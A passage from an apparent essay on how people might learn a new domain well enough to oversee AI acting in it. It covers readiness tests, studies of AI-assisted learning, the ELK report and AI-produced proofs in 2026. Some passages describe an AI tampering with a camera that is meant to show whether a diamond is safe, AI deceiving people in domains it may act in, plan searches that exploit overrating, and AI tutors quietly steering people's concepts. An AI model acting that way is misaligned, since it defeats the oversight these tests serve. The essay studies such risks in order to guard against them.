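*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this with everyday objects. Participants learned what shallow, partial and deep understanding look like on a seven-point scale, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. They claimed more understanding before they tried to explain the items than afterwards. This illusion of explanatory depth is larger for mechanisms than for facts,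 film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, and other researchers have found it in experts as well as novices.

People may be confusing knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to pair it with a phone, not to learn about radio waves. A nurse who adjusts memory machines every day could likewise feel sure of understanding them without knowing what they do to a neuron.

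People also mistake other people's understanding for their own. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well, and then reported, without any basis, that they understood it better themselves. People who search the internet for explanations and students who answer test questions with help from AI make a similar mistake. Messeri and Crockett fear that scientists who treat AI as a trusted colleague will do the same, and that science will "produce more but understand less".

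Explanations from an AI can make people feel that they understand something better when they don't. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people feel that they understood another AI system's decisions better, and those who felt this also tended to trust the system more. The study measured only perceptions, so it doesn't show whether people's understanding improved. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chromik and colleagues also tested understanding. After reading explanations of an AI system, people felt they understood it but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

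### Predicting new cases

A readiness test should therefore require people to apply what they have learned, such as by predicting how new patients with memory machines will fare. This would reveal who had only memorised the examples.

But people can make correct predictions for the wrong reasons. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) gives the example of Isaac Newton, who was asked which of three results with dice was the most probable: at least one six from six dice, at least two from twelve, or at least three from eighteen. Newton calculated correctly that the first was the most likely, with a probability of about 67%, against 62% and 60% for the others. But his explanation in words was wrong, and it would have given wrong answers to slightly different problems. For example, if the dice were loaded so that each showed a six a quarter of the time,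 at least two sixes from twelve dice (84%) would be more likely than at least one from six (82%). An examiner who asked only about fair dice would not have found the error.

Messeri and Crockett warn of a related mistake, the prediction–explanation fallacy, in which scientists treat a model built for prediction as an explanation of its subject. Even an accurate model may have little in common with the process that produced the data. Tests of memory machines should therefore include cases where the most likely wrong explanations would lead to different predictions. For example, if learners might believe a machine helps by strengthening old signals, examiners could include patients whose old signals are gone.

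A perfect score on 300 test cases is good evidence that the learners' error rate is below 1%, because people who got 1 case in 100 wrong would have only about a 5% chance of getting all 300 right. This holds only if the test cases resemble those the learners will have to judge later. An AI that searches for the plan people rate most highly will tend to find plans they overrate. If people badly overrate 1 plan in 100 and the AI considers 1,000, about ten of those plans will be badly overrated, and one of them may well get the highest rating. Examiners should therefore draw their cases from the plans the AI would propose, and should pay somebody to look for plans that fool the learners.

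### Solving problems without the AI

People who can predict well only with an AI's help cannot check what it does. Several trials have compared how people perform with AI and after it is taken away, and the two can differ widely.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with GPT Base, which worked like the standard ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which used material from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only ordinary resources such as textbooks. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

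| Group | Practice score compared with control | Exam score compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | about the same |

The control group had the lowest practice scores, but on the exam it did as well as the GPT Tutor group and better than the GPT Base group. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores without measurably improving what students could do alone. The students were also too optimistic about how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

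Using AI can make adults worse at solving problems unaided within a quarter of an hour. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems and let some of them use GPT-5, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these problems, compared with 74% for the control group. They also skipped 20%, compared with 11%, even though wrong answers carried no penalty.

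This experiment probably exaggerated the effect. It excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment replaced this filter with a short test before practice, and the gap shrank to 71% with AI against 77% without. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Most people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of the difference in scores.

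Fractions are familiar to adults, so Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, came closer to testing a new domain. They asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where both researchers work, reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

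The quiz is a useful model for a readiness test because Shen and Tamkin designed it around the skills people need to supervise AI. Developers had to find errors, read code and explain concepts, but not write code, since remembering the exact form of a command matters less when an AI can supply it. The gap between the groups was largest on finding errors, the skill an overseer most needs to keep.

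Some of the developers with AI still learned well. Those who had the AI write code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%, whereas those who handed over the whole task averaged 39%. These averages each rest on very few developers, because about 26 people were divided among six patterns of use. But other studies also suggest that the design of the help matters. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) found that students with a standard chatbot felt that they understood a lot but learned the least, while students given guided hints learned the most. *AI Cosmos* (2026) found that immediate gains were about half a standard deviation larger with a purpose-built tutor than with a plain assistant. In an experiment with 274 people, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human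 tutor-authored help* found that worked solutions from ChatGPT raised mathematics scores by 17%, compared with less than 2% for people who had no help.

The trials show that examiners cannot use work people did with AI to judge what they have learned, but they do not show that people should learn a new domain without AI.

An unaided test can also be too strict. Astronomers need telescopes to find distant planets, and people may reasonably keep using a calculator or a simulation in a new domain. But during the test they should get no help from the system they will have to oversee, or from another system likely to make the same mistakes.

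### Agreement and rewording

People could pass both of these tests and still have no settled answer to their original question, like the two teams that disagreed about Bob's memory. To find out whether a question has become determinate, examiners have to give people all the facts of a case and see whether they still need to choose what the question's words mean.

They could do this by teaching two groups separately and comparing their answers. The raw rate of agreement can be misleading, because groups that mostly say "yes" will often agree by chance. Suppose each group says that 80% of patients remember. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say "yes" for 64% of patients and both say "no" for 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, they have covered only half the distance between chance and perfect agreement:

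(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

High agreement may come from a shared teacher rather than from the subject, especially if the same AI taught both groups. Messeri and Crockett describe how this could happen across a whole science. Researchers who start with the same data can reach different conclusions because they make dozens of small judgements during the analysis. When everyone adopts the same AI tool, its developers have already made many of those judgements, and users may not realise there was anything to decide. They may believe they are considering every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those the tool handles well. Agreement is therefore better evidence if the groups learn from different teachers and meet the cases in a different order, and better still if their members have different training and experience.

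Disagreement is often more informative. If the groups describe a patient the same way but give different verdicts, the question is probably still unsettled. If their descriptions differ too, at least one group has more to learn about the facts. A majority vote would hide which of these had happened.

A rewording test looks for the same problem within one group. An examiner might tell some people that Bob recalled the word "Paris" with the help of a machine, and tell others that a machine produced the word and Bob said it. Everyone also gets the same full account of what happened in Bob's brain, so the wording should not change the answer of anyone with a settled concept of remembering. If answers do change with the wording, people are still deciding what "remember" means as they go along. The examiner should also vary the order of the cases, since Edwin's verdict on aeroplanes depended on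 where he first saw one.

Stable answers can still be bad. Both groups could settle on the definition of health that lets the mirror-imaged dog starve, and apply it consistently however the examiner words the case. So examiners would also need to compare the answers with what people originally wanted to know.

### A rule for release

This is a reconstruction of how Dalrymple's rule and these tests could work together. Before learning begins, people write down which questions about the domain matter and why, and set the test cases and pass marks. The domain stays closed to AI action unless the learners predict new cases correctly without the AI, separately taught groups agree when they have all the facts, and learners give the same answers when the questions are reworded. A high score on one test cannot make up for a failure on another, because each test detects a different fault.

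Setting the standard in advance matters because there will be pressure to lower it. If the AI could provide a cure, people will be tempted to accept a score just below the pass mark. Scientists face a milder form of this temptation when they interpret their own results. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends preregistration, which means publishing one's predictions and methods before collecting the data. When a prediction fails, people can discover that they understood less than they thought.

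The permission can be narrow. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes self-driving laboratories, in which an AI chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a defined domain. Similarly, an AI permitted to adjust memory machines in adults would not be permitted to put them in children or to design a new kind. It might begin by proposing each adjustment for people to approve, then make small adjustments on its own, and make larger ones only after people had correctly predicted the results of the small ones. In the toy example, people would lower the distance only for the cases on which they had passed.

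Part of a domain may also be ready before the whole is. If the groups agree about which patients are in pain but not about which ones remember, the AI could be allowed to relieve pain while avoiding any treatment whose value depends on whether the patient remembers.

### Who has to pass

Specialists are the obvious people to take the tests, because few others have time to learn how a machine interacts with neurons. But they too are prone to the illusion of explanatory depth, and narrow training may leave them all with the same blind spot. Shiffrin and colleagues list several illusions that would affect everyone who relies on these specialists. People who do not understand something may assume that the best experts understand it completely. Listeners may assume that an explanation is correct and that the speaker understands it well, while the speaker may assume that the listeners have followed.

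An official who signs the permission for AI to act in a domain should be able to say which test cases the specialists passed, which they failed, and what the AI may do that nobody tested. These questions have plain answers, and an examiner could set officials a short test on them. Officials do not need to predict how a neuron will behave.

The public's role depends on the kind of question. Specialists can establish that a machine supplied the word "Paris", and laypeople have no reason to repeat that work. But whether this counts as remembering may affect whose testimony a court accepts, and knowing about neurons gives specialists no special authority over what courts are for. The Harvard doctors who proposed a new criterion for death had the relevant medical knowledge, yet some families and one state legislature did not accept it. If only specialists can answer a domain's questions, the domain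 is determinate only for them, and the AI would be acting on everyone else using concepts they do not share.

A practical standard might be that ordinary people chosen at random, after a few weeks of teaching, can understand the questions that affect them and give stable answers. Requiring this of every citizen would keep almost every domain closed to AI. Success among those chosen would show that the public could learn the concepts, even if most people never do. But being able to learn them may not be enough. Kim and colleagues warn that laypeople are especially likely to fall behind as AI advances, and that technologies people cannot understand have often deepened social divisions. If only a small part of the public ever learns the new concepts, the rest will have to trust judgements they could in principle have made themselves.

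### Closing a domain again

No test is perfect, so people will sometimes open a domain to AI too early. They can then withdraw the AI's permission, but this does not undo what it has already done. Doctors can switch off a memory aid that a patient has worn for a week, but after ten years the patient may have lost the ability to recall anything without it. Withdrawing permission to make mirror-image organisms does not remove one that the AI has already released into the sea.

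The test should be stricter when mistakes can't be reversed. Suppose a mistaken decision does one unit of harm a month. If people notice after six months and can put everything right, the total harm is 6 units. If the harm continues for fifty years whatever they do, the total is 600, so for the same benefit they should accept only a hundredth of the risk of being wrong. For some irreversible actions, no realistic test could provide that much assurance, and it is then sensible to open only the reversible part of the domain to AI.

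Irreversible changes cause a further problem for staged learning because they can move the world outside the range where human concepts are determinate. If most people already wear memory machines when the concept behind them turns out to be confused, AI can no longer avoid questions about who remembers what. People then have to learn the domain while living in it, and the hold can only prevent further changes.

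A decision to let AI act in a domain stays reversible only while people are prepared to close the domain to AI again. King argues that AI systems that do science should keep complete records of where their results came from. With such records, people who discovered a faulty concept could trace every action the AI had based on it. They would also need somebody who could take over the work. Participants in the trial by Liu and colleagues did worse on fractions after about ten minutes with an AI. A hospital that had relied on one for ten years might no longer employ anyone who could manage a patient's memory without it. Repeating the unaided test every year would reveal this while there was still time to train someone.

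## Whether people can learn fast enough

Learning a domain and testing the people who have learned it both take time. An AI system may discover useful new actions faster than people can study them. Staged learning would then produce a growing backlog of closed domains, and people would be more tempted to lower the pass mark as it grew.

People need concepts only for the domains in which AI will act, not for everything an AI knows, and those concepts only have to be good enough for the questions people care about. Even this could take too long to learn, and the ELK report contains an argument for thinking so.

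### Prediction without science

Christiano and colleagues arrive at the argument while looking for better training data. To expose a reporter that simulates a human, they need cases that the simulated human would get wrong, so they want better-informed people to do the labelling. They suppose that AI assistants help people do science fast enough for human understanding to keep pace with the machine's. The assistants must also be trustworthy, and several proposals would train them only on tasks that can be broken down repeatedly until a person can judge each piece directly. Christiano and colleagues say these proposals are incomplete and may fail, but assume that they work in order to see whether a problem remains.

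The predictor gets its knowledge through gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers in whatever direction reduces its errors. Science improves people's models of the world through changes that they understand. There is no particular reason to expect both methods to need the same effort to gain the same knowledge. Where gradient descent needs less, an assistant that could teach people everything the SmartVault's AI has learned might take far more computation to train than the AI itself. The AI could then tamper with the camera by a method that nobody could have learned about with the computation available.

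Their example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A more powerful successor might cost much less to train than a system that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does, though nobody has built the second system, so its cost is a guess. Biology has already moved some way towards prediction without explanation. King observes that neural networks often predict accurately without the explicit theories that scientists have traditionally favoured, and AlphaFold's database holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins.

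The argument rules out a method that must work in every case while adding little expense or delay compared with an AI trained without safeguards. Staged learning can allow a longer delay. If people need thirty years to understand some part of biology, developers wait thirty years before letting AI act on it. This would be hard to enforce, because a developer who skipped the wait would have the more useful product. Waiting also does nothing about an AI that deceives people in domains where it is already allowed to act.

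### Searching for a model that people could use

If gradient descent learns so efficiently, people might use it to improve their own world model. Christiano and colleagues consider a speculative method called imitative generalisation, which has three parts:

1. Describe a range of changes that people could make to their world model, for instance by reading and accepting a set of notes.
2. Train a network to predict how people, with AI assistants, would make predictions after each possible change.
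3. Search for the change that would let people predict best.

Suppose doctors have to predict which of 100 patients will still recall a fact after their memory machines are turned off. They now get 60 right. The network estimates that they would get 75 right after reading a note about the strength of the signals, and 90 right after reading one about their timing, so the search picks the note about timing for the doctors to study. No doctor has to read the rejected note, so the search can cover millions of notes.

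Searching for the best model that the same amount of computation can find might close the gap between science and gradient descent. The hope is that the notes this search selects would add to what people know without changing the meanings of words such as "diamond" and "robber", much as someone can learn about transistors and still recognise a chair. But the search rewards only good predictions, and the model that predicts best may not include the concepts of a diamond or a robber. People who adopted such a model could predict what the camera would show next without knowing how to say whether the diamond was in the room.

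Staged learning would be especially prone to this failure, because learners could fail in this way and still appear to succeed. For example, doctors might learn a model that predicts every scan and every word a patient says but has no term for remembering. They would score perfectly on predicting new cases, and an examiner would discover the loss only by asking the questions that people wrote down before the learning began. Requiring people to keep giving the same answers in familiar cases would not settle the unfamiliar ones, just as the old labels did not.

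### Understanding a finished model

Christiano and colleagues suggest that even if people can't discover the best model through science, they may be able to understand it once they have it, by inspecting it and watching how it makes its predictions. They compare this to aliens who are simulating our universe and give us the code and a computer to run it on. Working out the rules from inside the universe might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code, people could look for the parts that correspond to tables and diamonds, and the right correspondence might be obvious once somebody found it. They suggest that this could take "a mere few years".

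Human science also has findings that were hard to reach but easy to understand. King describes how, in 1986, Don Swanson connected published evidence about fish oil, blood thickness and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. No paper had linked fish oil to the disease, and no scientist can read everything relevant. Once the separate literatures had been brought together, a doctor could follow the idea in a minute.

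The figures of tens of thousands of years and a few years are intuitions, and the authors want more than that. They want to describe how people would recognise a correct correspondence for any model they might receive. A correspondence that merely feels right could be a human simulator, so the reply leads back to the problem of training an honest reporter. It is still encouraging for staged learning, because it separates the time needed to learn a domain from the time needed to discover it. How long the learning would take depends partly on people, and psychologists and economists have some evidence on this.

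### How long new concepts take

The psychologist Susan Carey studies how people form concepts that they cannot define in terms they already have. Her best-known example, in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), is counting. Many two-year-olds can recite the numbers up to ten but understand little of what the words mean. To test their understanding, an experimenter sets out a pile of toys and asks for a certain number. At first a child gives one toy when asked for one, and a handful when asked for any other number. The child typically takes another six to nine months to learn what "two" means, and some months more to learn "three". At around three and a half, the child grasps that each word on the list stands for one more than the word before, and can then hand over any number they can count to. The process takes a year or more, even though adults around the child already have the concept and are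 eager to teach it.

On Carey's account, learners first memorise a set of words and how they relate to each other, and only gradually work out what the words stand for. Older children show a similar delay with fractions. Carol Smith, Gregg Solomon and Carey interviewed pupils from third to sixth grade and asked whether someone who kept dividing a number would ever get to zero. Children who did not think of numbers between 0 and 1 tended to say yes, and to think that matter would also run out if someone kept cutting it. Some still held these views after several years of arithmetic lessons.

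Adult experts are better at studying than three-year-olds, so we can't use these results to predict how long staged learning would take. But they suggest that a good teacher cannot simply hand over a new concept, even one the whole community already has. Even Go professionals needed more than a year to get the full benefit of their new programs.

Communities can learn more slowly than their members. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientists lived. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field. The number of papers by people who had never collaborated with the scientist rose by more than 8% on average, which made up for the decline within about five years. These papers drew on different earlier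 work and were unusually likely to be highly cited.

An 8% increase is much smaller than the title implies, and papers are only a rough measure of concepts. But the newcomers almost certainly had some of their ideas before the death, so some of the delay must have come from reluctance to challenge the person in charge. Staged learning could reduce this reluctance by giving a new domain to several groups with no common leader. The problem would be worse if the most eminent specialist in memory machines also decided when everyone else was ready.

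### Mathematics since October 2026

Mathematicians are now finding out how fast experts can absorb what machines discover. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

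People can know that a proof is correct without understanding it if a computer has checked it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, says that around 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the main theorem. Leech and colleagues put the share with complete certificates at 42%, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it at about a third. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none had Lean code.

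A person still has to check that the code states the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Xena gives a plausible Lean version that is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For a longer theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines. People therefore have to understand the statement, but they can trust the result without following the proof. The owner of the vault would rely on an honest reporter in a similar way.

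People are taking longer to understand the proofs. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost all of them had apparently not yet been understood by any human. One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. The proof depends on a recursive code unlike the ones specialists had been using.

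Other proofs use ideas that people already had. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite technique from his own work in the solutions to two very different problems. Specialists who know the technique should be able to absorb those solutions much faster than a proof built on an alien code. Henry Wilton named three problems on the list that he cared about, said there were at least ten more, and expected to need months to check and digest the proofs.

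Bad writing accounts for part of the delay. theHigherGeometer (2026) relays a complaint that most of the papers were hard to read even for experts, and a report that Claude produced a better-written version of the Unique Games paper on request. OpenAI has promised clearer papers and funding for workshops on understanding major results. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who wants his profession to give less credit for proving a theorem first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof for it.

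The Riemann hypothesis is the clearest example of a proof being checked faster than people can understand it. The hypothesis describes how regularly the prime numbers are spread, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude and written in about 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day, four separate checks had finished without an error (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The two organisations that look after Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in the proof (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Everybody could now know that the hypothesis was true, but Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proofs, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted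 in McBurnett).

The proof then shrank from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 within five days, miho reports in the Czech news item *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. Someone who read a line a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 145 years for the first version and less than eight months for the second. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a guide for human readers, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen other hypotheses that it does not prove outright. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. It leaves one arithmetic bound to be filled in, a gap that the machine-checked proof does not have.

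Twelve days after the release, people had a short outline of an argument they had failed to find for 167 years, and knew which part they still had to work out. This supports the idea that a finished product takes much less time to understand than to discover. But a formal proof is unusually easy to study because it defines every term and justifies every step. A neural network that predicts how patients will behave comes with no definitions.

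Alpöge's argument establishes the theorem, and anyone who needs only to know whether the hypothesis is true can rely on it. Some philosophers would still not call it a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, starts from a similar thought by the mathematician William Thurston, that mathematics produces understanding rather than just theorems. They are right that most mathematicians want insight, but if insight were part of the meaning of "proof", there would be no simple way to say that Alpöge's argument establishes the theorem.

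Machines are meanwhile getting faster. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days to write out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in early September, and that by 9 November the company could do it in 30 hours, almost nine times as fast. No one has reported a comparable change in how fast mathematicians understand proofs.

The Riemann hypothesis, like the questions AlphaZero answered about chess, was determinate from the start, so mathematicians don't have to settle what it means. People will probably take longer to learn a domain where they must also settle what "remember" means. For example, American lawyers took thirteen years to get from the Harvard committee's criterion for death to a model law.

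### Thirty-six groups at once

The number of people needed for staged learning depends on how many domains are to be opened each year and how long each takes to learn. Suppose people want to open 12 domains a year, and each takes three years of study. Then 12 × 3 = 36 domains will be under study at once. The readiness test requires two separately taught groups in each domain, so 72 groups will be needed. If people can staff only 24 domains at a time, they will finish 8 a year, 4 fewer than they want to open, and after ten years 40 will be waiting.

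These numbers are possible to meet, and the October papers lead to a similar conclusion. If a specialist needs two weeks to digest the solution to one problem, the 372 problems will take 744 weeks, which a hundred specialists could finish in less than eight weeks. A release of that size every month would keep about 170 specialists permanently busy. Mathematics has that many, but it has to keep replacing them. Henry Bradford told Proofs and Prompts that he worried most about the next generation, because bright young people may no longer have the incentive to spend years learning the craft.

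Extra groups don't save time when one domain presupposes another. For example, people have to settle what counts as remembering with a machine for a single patient before they can sensibly ask whether two patients who share a memory machine have one memory or two. If each of the 12 domains depends on the one before, learning them all takes 36 years, however many groups there are. If the 12 fall into four layers of three, and each layer depends only on the layer below, it takes 12 years with enough groups.

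Help from AI shortens the time spent reading, calculating and practising. Suppose these take two of the three years in each domain, and the doctors spend the third watching what happens to patients. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, each domain takes 1.2 years instead of three, and the chain of 12 domains takes 14.4 years. Even with infinitely fast help, the chain would take 12 years, because the doctors would still have to observe patients for a year in each domain.

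People have one advantage, because they decide which domains to open. A machine may find a thousand new things to do in a year, but people can choose the dozen they most want, though they then lose whatever benefits the others would have brought. This assumes that people can learn every domain in a reasonable time.

### Concepts that may be too large

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the project of explaining neural networks by their internal workings can succeed only if a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is true. The conjecture is that people can understand the algorithms that neural networks learn when they generalise, that is, when they use regularities in their training data to handle cases they have not seen.

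The case for it is that regularities make shorter descriptions possible. A year of measurements of a swinging pendulum would fill many pages, but an equation and the starting position are enough to reproduce them. A network that handles new cases well must have picked up some regularity of this kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that brevity is not enough. A compressed computer file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They also accept that some networks memorise answers or depend on collections of faulty rules of thumb, so a system can be useful without having learned anything worth explaining.

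They draw on the physicist David Deutsch, who argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that human beings can in principle understand anything that can be explained. On his view, a mind could exceed ours only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with computers. If he is right, a concept seems too hard only because nobody has yet explained it well. Bessis gives an example from his own research, a theorem whose proof takes only a few pages once the preliminary definitions are right. The shortening of the Riemann proof by 99.6% also supports this view.

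Sceptics can point out that people can hold little in mind at once. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, Halford and colleagues (2005) asked people to interpret graphs in which several factors jointly affected an outcome, so they had to consider the factors together. Accuracy and speed fell when the number of factors rose from three to four, and with five, people did no better than chance. If a machine's concept of a stable memory depends on forty factors that interact in this way, no doctor will see it at a glance.

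Experts get round such limits by treating a familiar pattern as a single item. A chess master who sees a castled king doesn't think separately about the king, the rook and the pawns. Programmers seem to do something similar. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) suggests that research on how people understand software may help with machine-written proofs. Letovsky's thesis from the 1980s used records of what programmers said aloud as they worked on code, and included a computer model of how to recognise recurring motifs. If the forty factors fall into four familiar groups, a doctor may be able to learn the concept after all. The disagreement is about whether machine concepts break up into pieces like this, and the answer may differ from one concept to the next.

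Writing things down helps less than Deutsch's argument suggests. With a table of all forty factors, a doctor could look up the machine's verdict on any patient and correctly predict what would happen. But the doctor might still have no view on whether the patient remembers, because the table doesn't explain how the verdict relates to memory. A team that divides the factors among its members can have the same problem if nobody on the team can connect the parts to the question the patient's family is asking.

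Deutsch could be right about what people can understand in principle, but an explanation that took four hundred years to learn would be of little use to a patient. People deciding whether to open a domain can do so without settling the general dispute, by asking several groups to try to learn the concept from the best explanations available and seeing whether any group passes the test. Failure would not prove that the concept is unlearnable, since somebody may soon find a better explanation. Until then, the doctors might let the AI choose the timing of signals that the doctors understand, and refuse any treatment that it can justify only with the table.

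## How AI help changes the concepts people adopt

AI help could let people learn a new domain much faster, but it also gives the AI some control over what they learn. If people learned a bad lesson about what "remember" means for patients with memory machines, they would have no equivalent of lost chess games to reveal the mistake. If the order of experience can decide what a word covers, as it did for the islander who first saw aeroplanes either in the air or on the ground, then whoever chooses the examples, words and order of lessons helps to decide what the word covers.

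Suppose an AI tutor trains doctors to use the machines. It has a name for machines that strengthen a signal, but none for machines whose users can't tell supplied memories from their own. The first cases it presents are patients whose memories still come mostly from their own neurons. It calls them patients who remember, without mentioning that anyone might disagree. It also gives the same course in every hospital.

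The tutor can have all these effects without saying anything false about the machines or the patients, so solving ELK would not prevent them. A solution would provide an honest reporter that gives true answers to the questions people ask, but the tutor affects which questions they ask and what they mean by them. Researchers have studied all four kinds of influence, but they have mostly measured people's words, opinions and judgements rather than the boundaries of their concepts.

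### Names for some distinctions and not others

People pick up words from a chatbot quickly and mostly without noticing. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that kept to one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

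The researchers also looked for words characteristic of ChatGPT in 737,083 hours of unscripted podcasts, the latest from April 2026. They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by tracking other words with a similar history. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than estimated 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly.

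"Delve" later fell to 15% below the estimate. Speakers may have started to avoid it because it had become notorious as a sign of AI writing, but newer models also use it less. Other words, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed popular. Probably nobody at OpenAI chose these words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes research that traces the overused words to the stage of training in which models learn from human ratings.

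These studies measured vocabulary. Someone who says "mug" instead of "cup" has probably only changed a label. A new word matters more if it brings a new distinction, and there is less evidence on this. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine practitioners who had to write criteria for judging a language model's output, using a tool that could suggest some. Eight were pleasantly surprised that the suggestions reflected what they wanted. One at first thought seven criteria were too many, but after deleting some found nothing to add. The suggestions may have covered what this person wanted, or reading them may have made it harder to think of others.

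A comparison with people who never see the list can help separate these explanations. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, describe an experiment by Choi and colleagues in which analysts had to identify the topics in a set of texts. Those who saw a model's list of topics produced different lists from those who did not. This is closer to the concern for staged learning, because nobody will later count the topics an analyst leaves out at this stage.

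### The examples that come first

The practitioners also changed their criteria as they read more of the model's output, which *Who Validates the Validators?* calls criteria drift. The model had to pick out well-known people and things from tweets, and two practitioners first required every item it picked to be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, they wanted to require this of only most items. Five of the nine practitioners reinterpreted a criterion to better fit the model's behaviour.

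Relaxing the rule may have been sensible, since a rule written in advance can turn out to be stricter than anyone needs. One participant said "it's hard to know until you see it". But participants might have kept the strict rule if they had seen a better model's outputs, which would mean their standard depended on the examples they were shown. The study can't test this, because nobody saw a different set of outputs first. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar changes and raises the same doubt about how much people are refining their standards and how much they are just reacting to the outputs they see.

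Criteria drift could weaken a readiness test. If the first fifty patients a doctor meets all have machines that occasionally invent a memory, the doctor might come to regard this as a normal part of remembering. Even setting a pass mark in advance would not prevent this if people reinterpreted it afterwards.

A biased selection of examples can change people's judgements within minutes. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants repeatedly saw six people of different races and sexes and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated photographs and 38% afterwards. A comparison group that looked at abstract patterns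 showed no such increase.

The participants had read a definition of "financial manager". The photographs changed their judgement of who was likely to meet it, but not the definition itself. In a familiar domain, people can later use the definition to correct such an impression, but in a new domain there may be no definition yet, and people might base one on whichever cases come to mind.

### Answers presented as settled

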